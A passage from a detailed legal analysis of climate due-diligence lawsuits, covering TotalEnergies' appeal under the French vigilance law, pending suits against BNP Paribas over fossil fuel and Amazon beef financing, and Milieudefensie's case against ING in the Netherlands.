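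The six months run from the date TotalEnergies formally received the judgment, so the deadline is 25 December 2026 at the earliest. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027 for a procedural hearing before the judge who prepares it for trial. A ruling on the new plan will probably come later.

It is unclear how strict that ruling could be. If the new plan listed the 342 Mt, forecast a rise to 400 Mt, and offered only some biofuel and advice to customers, it would no longer be incomplete, but the judges could still doubt that its measures suit the risk. They might reject a plainly inadequate plan without naming the correct percentage, much as a judge can find a driver careless without fixing the ideal speed. They would find it harder to judge a plan that slowed the rise in emissions but did not stop it.

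Notre Affaire à Tous' *Victory* suggests that the court could order further measures if it finds the new ones insufficient. Under the vigilance law, the judges could probably only tell TotalEnergies to improve its plan again, since they have said they can't dictate detailed measures. Article 1252 of the Civil Code might allow more, because it lets a judge order reasonable measures to prevent or stop ecological damage. TotalEnergies argues that this requires proof of its fault and of a causal link to the damage. The court will not decide the question until it knows what the new plan contains.

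The court ordered TotalEnergies to complete a document and act on it, and to pay each claimant €20,000 towards legal costs. The campaigners' press release says that the court found the company "liable", which is misleading if it suggests that the company must pay for climate damage. Euronews' *Paris court rules TotalEnergies must account for indirect emissions* (2026) more accurately calls the ruling a partial victory that does not make the company directly liable for what its customers do.

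### The appeal

TotalEnergies initially welcomed the judgment, saying the next day that it had received the ruling "with satisfaction" and would add to its plan, according to Argus Media's *TotalEnergies ‘satisfied’ with French court ruling* (2026). It intended to draw on its sustainability report, which already describes how it helps customers reduce emissions by developing electricity and biofuels. This suggests the company expected to comply without changing its strategy much.

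It announced an appeal a month later, on 27 July. The order remains in force during the appeal, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

TotalEnergies (2026) again argues that climate change falls outside the law because it is a global phenomenon, and quotes the prosecutor's view that it is essentially the responsibility of states. This is the weaker of its two main arguments, because the judges never made the company responsible for all of climate change.

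TotalEnergies' argument about customers is better. It says that if companies must control the risks from customers' use of their products, the same will apply to makers of weapons, aircraft and cars, which would be incompatible with the law's aims, legal certainty and the freedom to do business (Asharq Al-Awsat, *TotalEnergies to Appeal French Court Decision*). Parliament named suppliers and subcontractors in the law, so it may well have left out customers deliberately.

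The warning is more plausible for some of these industries than for others. Kerosene-fuelled airliners and petrol cars are almost certain to burn fossil fuel, although the amount depends on the owner, whereas an army may never fire a missile it has bought. A court applying the Paris test would have to ask in each case how close the product comes to making the harm inevitable, and companies have some reason to complain that they can't predict the answer. Debevoise already advises airlines, shipping companies, farm businesses and makers of steel, cement and chemicals to check whether their plans cover scope 3.

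The campaigners object that TotalEnergies wants to decide on new fossil fuel projects, organise the sale of the fuel and keep the profits, while attributing the emissions solely to its customers' choices (quoted in ESG Today's *TotalEnergies to Appeal Court Ruling Ordering it to Address Climate Risks*). Their objection is a fair reply to the claim that the company has no influence, but it does not explain why the law leaves customers out.

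The claimants have a better criticism of the judgment itself. At trial they argued that an injunction loses much of its purpose if the judge can't order specific measures. By their account, TotalEnergies planned to increase oil and gas production by about 3% a year for five years. A company could describe the resulting emissions in full, adopt a few measures and keep expanding. The judges answered that parliament chose this arrangement, and the parliamentary record supports them. As in the Shell appeal, the claimants established a duty, but the court did not set a numerical target.

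### What the EU's retreat changes

The EU adopted its own due diligence directive on 13 June 2024, partly inspired by the French law. Article 22 required companies to adopt and carry out a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy. The EU has since removed that article through the Omnibus directive, which reduces the burden of several sustainability laws. The Omnibus also raises the size at which companies are covered, requires them to do less to identify harm, and replaces the common European rules on civil liability with national ones.

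TotalEnergies argued that a separate article on climate plans in the EU due diligence directive showed that lawmakers had kept climate change apart from ordinary due diligence, and that nothing on climate would remain after the article's removal. The Paris judges held that the removal affected only the climate plans and left the general duties in articles 7 to 16 intact. They found a basis for climate due diligence in the directive's annex, which prohibits emissions that seriously damage health, food production or ecosystems.

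The judges overstated their case in calling it undeniable that this includes greenhouse gases, because the passage they quote does not mention those gases and could refer only to conventional pollution. MLex's *TotalEnergies appeals ruling over downstream emissions under French due-diligence law* (2026) reports that the company also disputes that the directive covers customers' activities. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on the directive's meaning, has not yet settled either point.

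The EU's changes do not decide the French case, because the order against TotalEnergies rests on the French law of 2017. The Omnibus lets member states keep stricter rules, although Debevoise cautions that these must stay within the directive's limits on national differences. The changes affect companies elsewhere in the EU more. Without article 22, a claimant there would have to persuade a court to read the annex as the Paris judges did, or rely on national law such as the Dutch duty of care. France also has to align its law with the directive, and parliament could narrow the law when it does so.

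## What do the suits against BNP Paribas claim, and could they succeed?

The Paris judges told TotalEnergies to include emissions from the oil it produces in its vigilance plan, but no French court has yet decided whether a bank's plan must cover harm done by its clients. Two pending suits against BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, raise that question. Campaigners filed both in February 2023. One concerns oil and gas companies that open new fields, and the other a beef producer whose suppliers allegedly cleared parts of the Amazon illegally.

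### The case about new oil and gas fields

Notre Affaire à Tous, Les Amis de la Terre (the French branch of Friends of the Earth) and Oxfam France sent BNP Paribas a formal notice on 26 October 2022. The bank refused their demands on 24 January 2023, and they sued on 23 February. *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026), a case tracker by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the case the world's first climate suit against a commercial bank.

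The groups' case, set out in Notre Affaire à Tous' *Writ of Summons* (2023), focuses on companies that develop new oil and gas fields, or new or larger coal mines, beyond the projects already committed to in 2021. The groups take that cutoff from the IEA's net-zero scenario. They argue that existing fields, mines and power plants would, over their lifetimes, emit more than the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C.

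Most of the claimants' evidence about the bank comes from research by campaign groups. According to this research, BNP Paribas provided $55 billion of finance for fossil fuel expansion between 2016 and 2021, more than any other European bank. It was also the world's largest financier of eight American and European oil majors, providing $43 billion over the same years. By the groups' count, the eight companies were involved in more than 200 new projects due for approval by 2025, which would emit 8.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

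These sums include bond and share issues but leave out loans made by one bank alone, which banks do not publish, so the true totals may be higher. The researchers allocated the money according to how much of each company's business was in fossil fuels, so the totals don't show how much of it paid for new fields.

The groups also cite an estimate by the consultancy Carbon4 Finance, commissioned by Oxfam France, that assigned the bank 749 million tonnes of emissions for 2020. That is more than France's territorial emissions that year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Like other financed emissions, the figure is only an accounting share of emissions from the activities the bank finances.

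The vigilance plan under attack came out in March 2022 and was six pages long. The groups allege several gaps in it:

- The plan mentions climate change only briefly, under "environmental issues", and does not analyse or rank the risks.
- BNP Paribas says that it has risk maps for each sector and assesses its clients, but it publishes neither the maps nor the results.
- The bank gives no total for its financed emissions. The only scope 3 emissions it counted were those from its employees' travel.
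- The plan does not show how much money goes to fossil fuel companies, or which of them are expanding.
- The bank's climate commitments are in other documents, and it publishes no report on whether it has carried out the plan.

The groups want the bank to publish its full emissions by fuel and by type of service. They also want a list of the fossil fuel companies and projects it supports, and a record of how it votes at those companies' shareholder meetings.

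### What the campaigners want the bank to stop

The groups want better disclosure, but their larger demand is that BNP Paribas stop providing new finance, including loans and help with bond and share issues, to any company that develops new fossil fuel projects. As worded, this would prevent the bank from lending TotalEnergies money even for a wind farm. A narrower ban would be easy to evade, though, because a company that borrows for a wind farm can spend more of its own cash on an oil field.

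The demands on investments are more gradual. The bank would buy no new shares or bonds in these companies. Where it already holds some, it would use its votes and contacts with management to press the company to give up new projects, and would sell if the company had not done so within two years at most. In September 2022 the bank's asset management arm held at least $2.7 billion in 70 such companies, including $1.1 billion in TotalEnergies.

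This difference partly follows the OECD texts. The groups accept that an investor with a minority stake is usually only directly linked to the harm, and so should start by using its leverage. But they say a bank that finances an expanding oil company contributes to the harm and has to stop. They also quote OECD guidance for investors that allows exclusion as a first response in highly damaging industries, although it treats divestment as a last resort in most cases.

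The bank would also have to cut emissions across all its business, including financed emissions, by at least 50% by 2030 and leave fossil fuels almost entirely by 2050. The formal notice had asked for 45%, measured from 2010. A UN expert group recommended the higher figure in November 2022, between the notice and the summons. Both percentages are based on the cuts the whole world has to make, and The Hague Court of Appeal later refused to apply such an average to Shell.

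### The bank's answers and its policies

In a reply quoted by Notre Affaire à Tous and its partners, BNP Paribas said that the law leaves vigilance measures to the company's discretion. The groups answer that judges must check whether those measures are reasonable. The TotalEnergies judgment partly supports both sides.

The bank said it referred to other documents to avoid repetition in an annual report several hundred pages long. This is a fair reason for the layout, but not a defence where the information is missing altogether. The bank also said that separate reporting rules, not the vigilance law, govern the publication of non-financial data. The Paris judges have since rejected a similar argument from TotalEnergies.

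The bank had explained its position on new fields in a climate report in April 2022. It chose not to ban all companies that explore for oil and gas, as long as their practices were cleaner than those of the facilities being closed. It pointed out that some Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change scenarios include new fields, and that world demand for oil was still growing. The campaigners object that the bank had called the IEA's net-zero scenario a reference, and had told shareholders in 2022 that new fields were no longer necessary. These statements are awkward for the bank, but a company can use a scenario for comparison without promising to follow every part of it.

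By the time of the summons, BNP Paribas had adopted these policies:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2017 | No finance dedicated to production or transport projects for Arctic oil and gas, shale or oil sands |
| 2020 | No finance for companies that develop new coal mines or coal plants; exit from coal by 2030 in the EU and OECD countries, and by 2040 elsewhere |
| 2022 | No finance for companies with more than 10% of their business in shale and oil sands, or more than 10% in the Arctic, or for oil and gas producers in the Amazon |
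| 2022 | Lending exposure to oil and gas production to fall by 12% between 2020 and 2025, and to oil production alone by 25% |
| January 2023 | Outstanding finance for oil extraction and production to fall by 80% by 2030, and for gas by 30% |

The bank announced the last and steepest of these targets on the day it rejected the formal notice, so the threat of a lawsuit may have had some influence.

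The campaigners say the targets still allow the bank to finance expansion. It could drop smaller clients and keep the oil majors. A company could also use a loan to develop a field, repay the loan before 2030 and run the field until 2050. Their best objection is that the targets cover only lending. If BNP Paribas lent an oil company less but helped it sell more bonds, the bank would meet its target and the company would have just as much money.

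An injunction concerns future conduct, so the bank's later plans will probably matter more to the judges than the six pages from 2022. The campaigners were still dissatisfied in November 2023, when Notre Affaire à Tous (2023) wrote to the bank asking for a fuller carbon account in the next plan and an analysis of the risks from conventional oil and gas, which the bank continued to finance. In 2025 they campaigned against the bank's support for liquefied natural gas. Notre Affaire à Tous' *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) cites an annual survey by campaign groups, *Banking on Climate Chaos*, which found that the bank's fossil fuel finance rose again in 2024.

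### The case about cattle in the Amazon

The other suit comes from Comissão Pastoral da Terra, a Brazilian organisation, and Notre Affaire à Tous. It concerns BNP Paribas's financial services to Marfrig, one of the world's largest beef producers. The claimants say that Marfrig's suppliers illegally cleared rainforest, seized land in protected indigenous territories and used forced labour on cattle farms. They also say that BNP Paribas gave Marfrig substantial support between 2019 and 2022 without making it conditional on a plan to end deforestation.

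The claimants want a new vigilance plan. According to Simmons & Simmons, they say the existing plan leaves the seizure of indigenous land, forced labour and methane emissions out of its list of risks. BNP Paribas had set itself a deadline of 31 December 2025 to stop financing companies in the sector that were not free of deforestation, and campaigners publicly reminded it of that promise as the date approached.

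This harm is much more like the polluted river than climate change. The damage happens in particular places, and the people who lose their land or are forced to work can describe what happened to them. The bank could also take an obvious step by refusing to lend unless Marfrig traces its cattle and stops buying from farms that clear forest. A court would not need to divide up a carbon budget to decide whether that condition is reasonable. Only the methane claim raises the problem of a danger with millions of contributors.

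In one respect, though, the fossil fuel case has the stronger causal link. Burning oil always emits carbon dioxide, which BNP Paribas can hardly dispute. Beef can be produced without illegally clearing rainforest, so the claimants in the beef case have to prove what particular suppliers did and what the bank knew about it.

Both cases also face the same legal obstacle. The vigilance law expressly covers a company's established suppliers, but Marfrig and the oil companies are the bank's clients. A parallel suit against the supermarket group Casino avoids this obstacle because it concerns suppliers of beef that Casino sold, which was allegedly linked to deforestation in Brazil and Colombia. Notre Affaire à Tous expected a hearing in that case at the end of 2026.

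### Where the two cases stand

Simmons & Simmons listed both BNP Paribas suits as pending in March 2026. In its annual report, published in June, Notre Affaire à Tous said that the parties to the fossil fuel case were still exchanging written arguments before a hearing on the merits. It gave no date for the hearing. Mediation failed in the Amazon case, which returned to the judge in 2025, and the parties are now arguing the merits there too.

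The Climate Litigation Database's *Notre Affaire à Tous Les Amis de la Terre, and Oxfam France* lists an appeal decision of 18 June 2024 among the documents for the fossil fuel case, but this is probably a copy of another case's ruling, filed under BNP Paribas by mistake or as background. The database's own summary of the case does not mention an appeal decision. The Paris Court of Appeal ruled on three vigilance cases that day, which Simmons & Simmons identify as the suits against TotalEnergies, the power company EDF and the water company Suez. Notre Affaire à Tous, which is a claimant against both TotalEnergies and BNP Paribas, also reports the ruling only under TotalEnergies.

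### Is lending one of the bank's own activities?

The vigilance law names subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, and a borrower is none of these. Notre Affaire à Tous and its partners answer that lending is the bank's own activity, so the plan must cover the harm that results from it. They point out that the law applies to companies above a certain size in every sector, including finance.

They also rely on the UN human rights office's 2017 advice that a bank's "own activities" include its decisions to provide financial products to clients. Under the OECD's guides, banks and investors should likewise look into the companies they finance. BNP Paribas itself declared in 2016 that it had to prevent human rights violations by the clients it finances, and it acknowledges in its vigilance plan that clients' activities may carry risks for people and the environment.

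This is a respectable argument, because the French parliament modelled the law on the UN and OECD texts. But the bank can reply that parliament adopted only part of them. Under those texts, a company must also respond to harm that it is linked to only through a business relationship, whatever the kind. The French law lists particular relationships and leaves out clients. Harm that a bank is linked to only through a loan does not obviously "result" from the bank's activities.

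The claimants have good reason to argue that BNP Paribas contributes to climate change. They say the damage from new fields is entirely foreseeable, and that the bank knowingly finances companies whose business is high-risk. These are two of the OECD's three conditions for contributing through finance alone. The third is that the bank lent without adequate checks. The claimants consider the bank's checks poor, while the bank says it assesses its clients before dealing with them. If the judges adopt the OECD's test, they will probably need to see those assessments.

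### Do a borrower's emissions result from the loan?

The TotalEnergies test looks at the causal link and the company's influence. No court has applied it to a lender, so any answer about whether the suits against BNP Paribas could succeed rests on analysis rather than a court ruling.

The test of influence looks easier for the claimants to meet. BNP Paribas excludes some clients, assesses others and publishes targets for the carbon intensity of what it finances. Debevoise advises companies to keep their vigilance plans consistent with their other climate statements. TotalEnergies' statements served as evidence against it, and BNP Paribas has published plenty of its own. Still, a bank has more control over whom it lends to than over what its clients do. It can cut its oil loans by 80% without any client pumping less oil, whereas TotalEnergies decides how much oil it produces.

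The causal link is harder to establish. Making a loan does not make emissions inevitable in the way that selling a barrel of oil does. The client may spend the money on repairs, dividends or solar panels. If the bank refuses to lend, a large oil company may still be able to pay for its new field from revenue, or another bank may provide the loan. A judge could reasonably conclude that the emissions result from the oil company's decision to drill rather than the bank's decision to lend.

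The claimants can reply that some loans involve very little of this uncertainty. If the bank helps pay for a particular oil field, it knows what the money will be used for, and the owner of a finished field has a strong reason to keep it running for decades. And if TotalEnergies still has a duty when a rival producer would sell the oil instead, BNP Paribas might still have one when a rival bank would make the loan.

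The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the bank does for its client:

| What the bank does | Link to the emissions | Influence over the client |
|---|---|---|
| Lends for a particular new oil field | Strong, unless other money would have built the field anyway | Considerable until it pays out the money |
| Makes a general loan to an oil company | Weaker, because the company chooses how to spend it | Some, through conditions and renewals |
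| Arranges a bond issue | Weaker, and the money comes from investors | Some before the sale, little afterwards |
| Buys existing shares on the stock market | Weak, because the money goes to the previous owner | A vote alongside many other shareholders |

The claimants' case is strongest against loans for particular oil fields, but their main demand covers every kind of finance for a company that is expanding production. They could defend this breadth by arguing that general loans free up money for drilling. The judges would then have to accept a much looser link between a loan and emissions than the one between a barrel of oil and the emissions from burning it.

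### What could the claimants win?

Even if the judges decide that the law covers clients, they will probably not order BNP Paribas to stop financing anyone, since they refused to dictate particular measures to TotalEnergies. The campaigners could more realistically expect an order requiring the bank to add clients' emissions to its risk map and adopt suitable measures of its own choosing.

The complaint about the risk map is the most likely to succeed. In December 2023 the Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to produce a map that properly identified, analysed and ranked its risks, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in June 2025. A plan that mentions climate change only in passing among other environmental issues seems open to the same criticism. But claimants need solid evidence. In February 2025 the Paris court dismissed a suit by trade unions against the railway company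 SNCF because their evidence was not detailed and concrete enough to justify ordering a new map. The campaigners against BNP Paribas can at least name companies, transactions and sums.

The claimants have two other legal grounds that might allow stronger orders. One is the Civil Code's rule on preventing ecological damage, which the Paris court has yet to apply to TotalEnergies. Under this rule, they would still have to establish causation by connecting the bank's lending to damage to the atmosphere.

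The other ground is the bank's own promise to "finance a carbon-neutral world by 2050", which the campaigners want the court to enforce as a binding commitment. This would spare the court from deciding whether clients' emissions result from the bank's activities. But the court would have to treat a general statement in an annual report as a legal obligation, and the promise does not mention new oil fields. If judges enforced it strictly, other banks might promise less.

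In October 2025, the Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers with claims that included its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. The company had to remove the claims and display the judgment on its website for 180 days, a milder remedy than an order to become carbon neutral.

Much now depends on TotalEnergies' appeal. If the appeal judges agree that the law does not cover customers' use of a company's products, BNP Paribas will be able to argue that borrowers are customers too, and that the law does not cover how they use their loans. Such a ruling would also weaken the Amazon case and affect a third vigilance suit, filed in June 2025, in which JURDI, an association of lawyers, objects to the bank's support for an Israeli government bond issue and the arms company Elbit Systems.

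## Can a court make a bank stop financing oil and gas companies?

The French vigilance law lists the business relationships a company must monitor, and borrowers are not on the list. The Dutch duty of care has no such list, so a judge can ask more directly whether a careful bank would lend as ING does. Milieudefensie sued ING over this question in the Amsterdam District Court on 28 March 2025, with around 30,000 co-claimants. ING filed its defence in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the court ruled that the case can proceed, but it has not yet considered whether Milieudefensie is right. Milieudefensie (2026) expects hearings in spring 2027.

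### What Milieudefensie wants the court to order

Milieudefensie's *Summons* (2025) contains four main demands:

1. ING must cut the total emissions from its own operations, its financing and its help with share and bond issues, compared with 2019.
2. It must also cut emissions in each sector it finances, at least as fast as in the IEA's net-zero scenario and compared with 2022. In most of these sectors it must reduce emissions per unit of output too, such as per tonne of steel.
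3. Within three months of the judgment, ING must stop providing new finance to any company still involved in new fossil fuel projects. Within twelve months it must end all finance for such companies, including existing loans. Both deadlines also apply if another company in the same group is involved in such projects.
4. Every year, ING must ask its large corporate clients for a plan that explains how they will help the world reach net zero by 2050, with figures for scopes 1, 2 and 3.

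The required cuts differ widely between sectors, as this selection shows:

| Emissions that ING must cut | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, all activities | 48% | 65% | 80% | 99% |
| All greenhouse gases, all activities | 43% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Oil companies, scopes 1 and 2 | 62.9% | 79.4% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Oil companies, scope 3 | 44.4% | 70.3% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
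| Gas companies, scope 3 | 41.5% | 78.3% | 89.5% | 97.7% |
| Electricity and heat | 71.5% | 100% | 103.3% | 104.2% |
| Iron and steel | 19.2% | 39.6% | 60.6% | 91.1% |
| Aviation | 0% | 6.1% | 30% | 73.8% |
| Homes | 40.5% | 66.2% | 83.7% | 97.6% |

A cut of more than 100% means that the sector removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits.

ING would have to achieve the cuts separately for its own loans and investments, for the assets it manages for others, and for the securities it helps to issue. It could not offset a rise in one category with a fall in another. If the judges find the percentages too high, Milieudefensie asks for lower ones, or for a duty to make serious efforts. It also proposes a declaration that ING acts unlawfully if it does not reduce emissions in line with 1.5 °C, so that the judges would not have to choose a percentage.

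In January 2024, Milieudefensie demanded that ING refuse large clients that failed to produce a Paris-compliant climate plan within a year, according to Common Dreams. A year later, it revised its demands so that ING would only have to ask for the plans. The legal scholars Christina Eckes and Philip Paiement link the revision to the Shell appeal ruling, as noted in the University of Amsterdam's *Rechter bepaalt of bank nog profiteert van klimaatcrisis*.

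The ban on financing companies with new projects remains very broad. Like the ban that campaigners want for BNP Paribas, it would stop the bank from lending an expanding oil company money even for a wind farm. ING told Milieudefensie in February 2024 that most oil and gas producers work both old and new fields, so the ban would in effect make it drop these clients. Milieudefensie replies that it does not want ING to leave overnight, and that clients can keep their bank by giving up new projects. ING is probably right that it would lose most large producers, because few are likely to abandon new fields to keep one lender, even with twelve months to negotiate.

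### Where the 260 million tonnes come from

On the day of the summons, Milieudefensie's president, Donald Pols, called ING "responsible for more than 260 megatons of CO2 emissions", TerraDaily reported. The figure is based on ING's own reporting, which gives 261.6 Mt for 2024 and includes other greenhouse gases. In a summary of its defence, ING (2026) says that about 99.99% of the emissions it reports come from its clients, which leaves roughly 26,000 tonnes for the bank itself.

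Most of the total is scope 3 emissions. In 2023 and 2024, ING reported 3.8 tonnes of clients' scope 3 emissions for every tonne of their scope 1 and 2 emissions. At that ratio, about 55 Mt comes from the clients' own operations and the energy they buy, and about 207 Mt from the rest of their value chains, including customers who burn their fuel.

This also explains why Milieudefensie's figure has quadrupled in two years. When it announced the case in January 2024, it put ING's emissions at 61 Mt for 2022, according to Dutch News' *Milieudefensie takes on ING with legal action on climate change* (2024). That figure left out the scope 3 emissions of ING's clients, which ING first reported for 2023.

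The 261.6 Mt is incomplete, because ING has not reported all the emissions linked to its asset management and its work on securities issues. It also counts some tonnes more than once, as scope 3 totals do. Milieudefensie says it is more than 1.75 times the emissions of the Netherlands. This gives a sense of scale, but the Dutch total counts each tonne once and only within the country's borders. In its summary of the summons, Milieudefensie uses the same factor for just the part of ING's loan emissions that has no reduction target, which it puts at just over 70%. That part would be closer to 1.2 times the Dutch total.

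The demanded cuts start from a different number, an estimate for 2019. ING published no figure for that year, so Milieudefensie extended a trend line back from four later years, leaving out 2021 as an outlier. This gave 64 Mt for scopes 1 and 2. Milieudefensie then used the 3.8 ratio to estimate scope 3, which brought the total to 308 Mt. A 43% cut would lower that to about 176 Mt by 2030, a third below the 2024 level. A court would need a firmer baseline before it could enforce such an order, and Milieudefensie has asked ING for the missing data.

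Milieudefensie also says that ING's financed emissions rose by 15% in 2025. If this refers to the same total, the emissions were back at around 300 Mt, and most of the reduction since 2019 had been reversed. The percentage alone does not show how much of the rise came from new lending and how much from changes in company values or better data.

In a court document on admissibility, ING (2026) objects less to the emissions figure than to how Milieudefensie interprets it. ING complains that Milieudefensie writes about emissions "by" ING, as if the bank released the gases itself. It calls them "paper emissions" because accounting rules assign them to the bank. This objection to the wording is fair, but the judges still have to decide whether ING is careless in what it finances.

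### The case for a bank's own duty

Milieudefensie argues that a court order would govern ING's own conduct and would not hold it liable for what its clients do. Oil fields and steelworks need money, and a bank decides whether to provide it and on what conditions. The Hague Court of Appeal reasoned similarly when it held that a duty covering scope 3 emissions would concern Shell's own conduct.

To show that this conduct is careless, Milieudefensie applies the criteria from the Dutch case about the open cellar hatch. There are five:

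- how serious the damage is;
- whether the defendant knew about it and could foresee it;
- how likely it is to occur;
- what kind of conduct creates the danger;
- how burdensome precautions would be.

Climate change is a serious and likely danger. To show that ING knew about it, Milieudefensie cites an internal ING report, *Climate Change: When Hell Freezes over*, which it dates to 2007. The report acknowledged that rising fossil fuel use contributes to global warming. Milieudefensie also argues that such a great danger justifies expensive precautions.

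The knowledge is hard to dispute, but the comparison with the hatch is weaker, because closing a hatch removes the danger, whereas ING cannot stop climate change by refusing loans. The Court of Appeal had similar doubts and did not use the criteria against Shell.

Milieudefensie's other main argument, which is more promising, relies on human rights together with the UN and OECD texts, both of which ING has endorsed. The texts cover harm that a company is linked to through any business relationship, and Dutch judges can take that into account without fitting borrowers into a statutory list. However, a bank that is only directly linked to harm is supposed to use its leverage, and neither text gives a percentage by which it must cut its financed emissions. The texts are therefore much stronger support for a duty to press oil clients to change than for a duty to cut emissions by 48%.

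Milieudefensie bases the 48% on the cut the whole world needs to make by 2030. It adds that ING should do at least as much as the average, because 97% of its revenue comes from countries in the Global North. ING answers that a bank's contribution depends on which loans it holds. Shell defeated the 45% target with the same objection.

A worldwide average fits a bank like ING somewhat better than an oil company, because ING lends to every high-emitting sector. But its mix of loans still differs from the world's. Under the IEA figures, a bank that lent mainly to airlines would need no cut by 2030, while one that lent mainly to power companies would need a cut of 71.5%. The demands for each sector reflect these differences but still apply a sector's average to every bank, whether it lends to the cleanest steelmakers or the dirtiest.

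### Do banking rules already settle the matter?

ING says that legislators have already decided how banks should help with the energy transition. According to ING, the EU wants banks above all to keep the financial system stable, and to publish information so that markets can respond. EU law does not prescribe emission cuts for individual banks. ING also says that legislators rejected policies that would force banks out of high-emitting sectors, because companies in those sectors need money to become cleaner.

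On this view, Milieudefensie is asking judges to pass a law that parliament chose not to pass. ING adds that an unwritten legal standard can exist only if it is intuitively clear to everyone, and no major bank accepts the standard Milieudefensie proposes. Some legal specialists are also uneasy about using the courts. In *Alle ballen op ING?*, Rank (2024) questions whether suing a single company is a suitable way to fight climate change. Rank, a professor of financial law at Leiden who also practises at the law firm NautaDutilh, warned in 2022 that the first Shell judgment could lead to suits against banks.

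In the Shell case, the Court of Appeal rejected the broad form of ING's argument. ING's requirement that a standard be clear to everyone would leave very little unwritten law, since the parties to a lawsuit usually disagree about what care requires. The financial stability rules mainly protect banks from the effects of climate change, rather than limiting the effects of bank financing on the climate.

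The rules could still affect what a judge orders. An order to end existing loans within a year might force ING to break contracts or sell loans at a loss, which would be hard to reconcile with its duty to remain financially sound. An order to stop making new loans would cause fewer such problems.

### Homeowners with an ING mortgage

ING's best example of how Milieudefensie's demands could go wrong is its mortgage lending, where emissions from the homes it finances would have to fall by 40.5% between 2022 and 2030. Milieudefensie suggested that part of this fall could come from customers repaying their loans, because ING counts a smaller share of a home's emissions as the debt shrinks.

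Suppose ING has lent €200,000 on a house worth €400,000, so it counts half of the house's emissions. If the owners repay 40.5% of the loan, ING counts just under 30%. ING's reported emissions have fallen as required, but the house's boiler burns as much gas as before. ING also points out that mortgages last up to 30 years and that it cannot make customers repay so much in eight.

New mortgages would be a problem too, since almost every home has some emissions. Draughty houses have the most, so a strict limit would give a bank a reason to avoid lending to the people who most need money for insulation. ING overstates the problem when it says it would have no room for any new mortgages before 2030. Its reported emissions also fall when existing customers insulate their homes or replace their boilers, although ING cannot make them do that either.

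Milieudefensie answers that mortgages account for only 2–3% of ING's reported emissions, and that the bank should concentrate on polluting companies. But Milieudefensie's demands would not allow this, because ING would have to meet the target for each sector separately. Still, the judges could reject the demand on homes and grant the one on oil companies. ING says all the demands have similar flaws, but a family with an old boiler is in a very different position from an oil producer with new fields.

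### A greener loan book or a greener world?

ING's central defence is that the demands would reduce its reported emissions without reducing emissions in the wider economy. The bank writes on its website that "ING's loan book might look greener – but the world would not be." If it sold all its mortgages and business loans tomorrow, its reported emissions would almost disappear, but its former clients would get their financing elsewhere and emit as much as before.

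ING can easily argue that other banks would take over its clients. Milieudefensie cites campaigners' research in which ING ranks 26th among 60 big banks by fossil fuel finance, with $106 billion. That is about 1.5% of the 60 banks' total.

ING also says the demands could slow the transition. A steelmaker that wants to replace its coal-fired furnaces may need a large loan. If ING provides it, the bank counts a larger share of the company's emissions for years before the new furnaces start up. ING would therefore have a reason to turn down a loan that would eventually cut emissions.

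Milieudefensie replies that ING can make room for such loans by financing less oil and gas. This works for the limit on ING's total emissions but not for the separate limit on steel, which has to fall by 19.2% by 2030 however much ING cuts elsewhere. Milieudefensie insists that a sector's growth may not come at the expense of its own target. ING's objection is therefore strong against the sector percentages but much weaker against the ban on financing companies that open new oil fields, which would not prevent ING from lending to a steelmaker.

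Milieudefensie argues that a court order is effective if it ends ING's own unlawful conduct, even if other banks provide the financing instead. It cites the Urgenda ruling and a Dutch appeal judgment on exports of F-35 fighter jet parts, in which judges refused to accept the state's partial contribution as an excuse. It also expects an order to encourage other banks to follow. ING calls the first argument circular, because any order would count as effective if its only purpose were to end the conduct it forbids. Both precedents concern the state, whereas in the Shell case the Court of Appeal did consider whether an order against a company would actually reduce emissions.

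ING tried to have the case thrown out on this ground before any hearing on the merits. It argued that Dutch class-action law requires a claimant to show that the people it represents would benefit if it won, and that Dutch residents gain nothing from lower figures in a bank's accounts. The district court rejected this argument, according to Climate Case Chart. Milieudefensie's *Our first win in the Climate Case against ING!* presents the ruling as a finding that the bank's reasoning was unconvincing.

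The ruling decided only whether the case can proceed. ING (2026) had explained in June that the court would not assess the content of the claims at this stage. A related argument, that Milieudefensie lacks a sufficient interest in what it asks for, also remains for a later stage. The scope 3 claim against Shell failed on that requirement, so ING still has its strongest defence.

### Whose case do ING's own targets help?

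In 2020 ING aimed to cut its finance for upstream oil and gas by 19% by 2040. By February 2024 it had promised to cut emissions from the oil and gas production it finances to half their 2019 level by 2030. It has also stopped financing new oil and gas fields directly, and says it will end general loans to companies that only find and produce oil and gas.

These commitments help Milieudefensie. They make it harder for ING to argue that absolute targets are unsuitable for a bank, since it has set one. They are also hard to reconcile with the argument that another bank would make any loan ING refused, because that argument applies equally to the loans ING has given up voluntarily. ING can answer that it gave them up partly to manage its own financial risks, and that a bank may choose to do things the law does not require.

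The same commitments could also help ING defend itself. Shell defeated the claim about its own operations by arguing that its existing target was strict enough, and ING could argue the same for upstream oil and gas. It can add that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, validated ING's targets in 2025. Milieudefensie objects that ING can change its policy at any time, but a similar argument failed against Shell.

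However, the defence covers only part of ING's business. Milieudefensie says ING has no target for the emissions behind the bonds it helps to sell, though the Dutch news site Follow the Money reports that ING has helped fossil fuel companies gain access to €83.2 billion since the Paris Agreement. The rule on companies that only produce oil and gas also does not cover ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, which start most new projects but run refineries, pipelines or trading businesses as well.

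Most of ING's other targets concern emissions per unit of output. ING could meet its target for cars, for example, by financing clients whose cars emit less per kilometre, even if those clients sold so many more cars that total emissions rose. ING considers such targets specific and effective, and Milieudefensie agrees that they are useful alongside targets for total emissions. But if the judges decide that a careful bank must reduce total emissions, ING cannot rely on these targets to show that it already does.

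### How much depends on the Shell ruling?

The Supreme Court's ruling on Shell will affect some parts of the case against ING much more than others:

| Step in Milieudefensie's argument | What the Shell ruling could change |
|---|---|
| Large companies must help to limit climate change, even beyond existing regulation | The Supreme Court could confirm or narrow this duty, which every demand needs |
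| The duty covers a bank's lending | Probably little, because Shell is not a lender |
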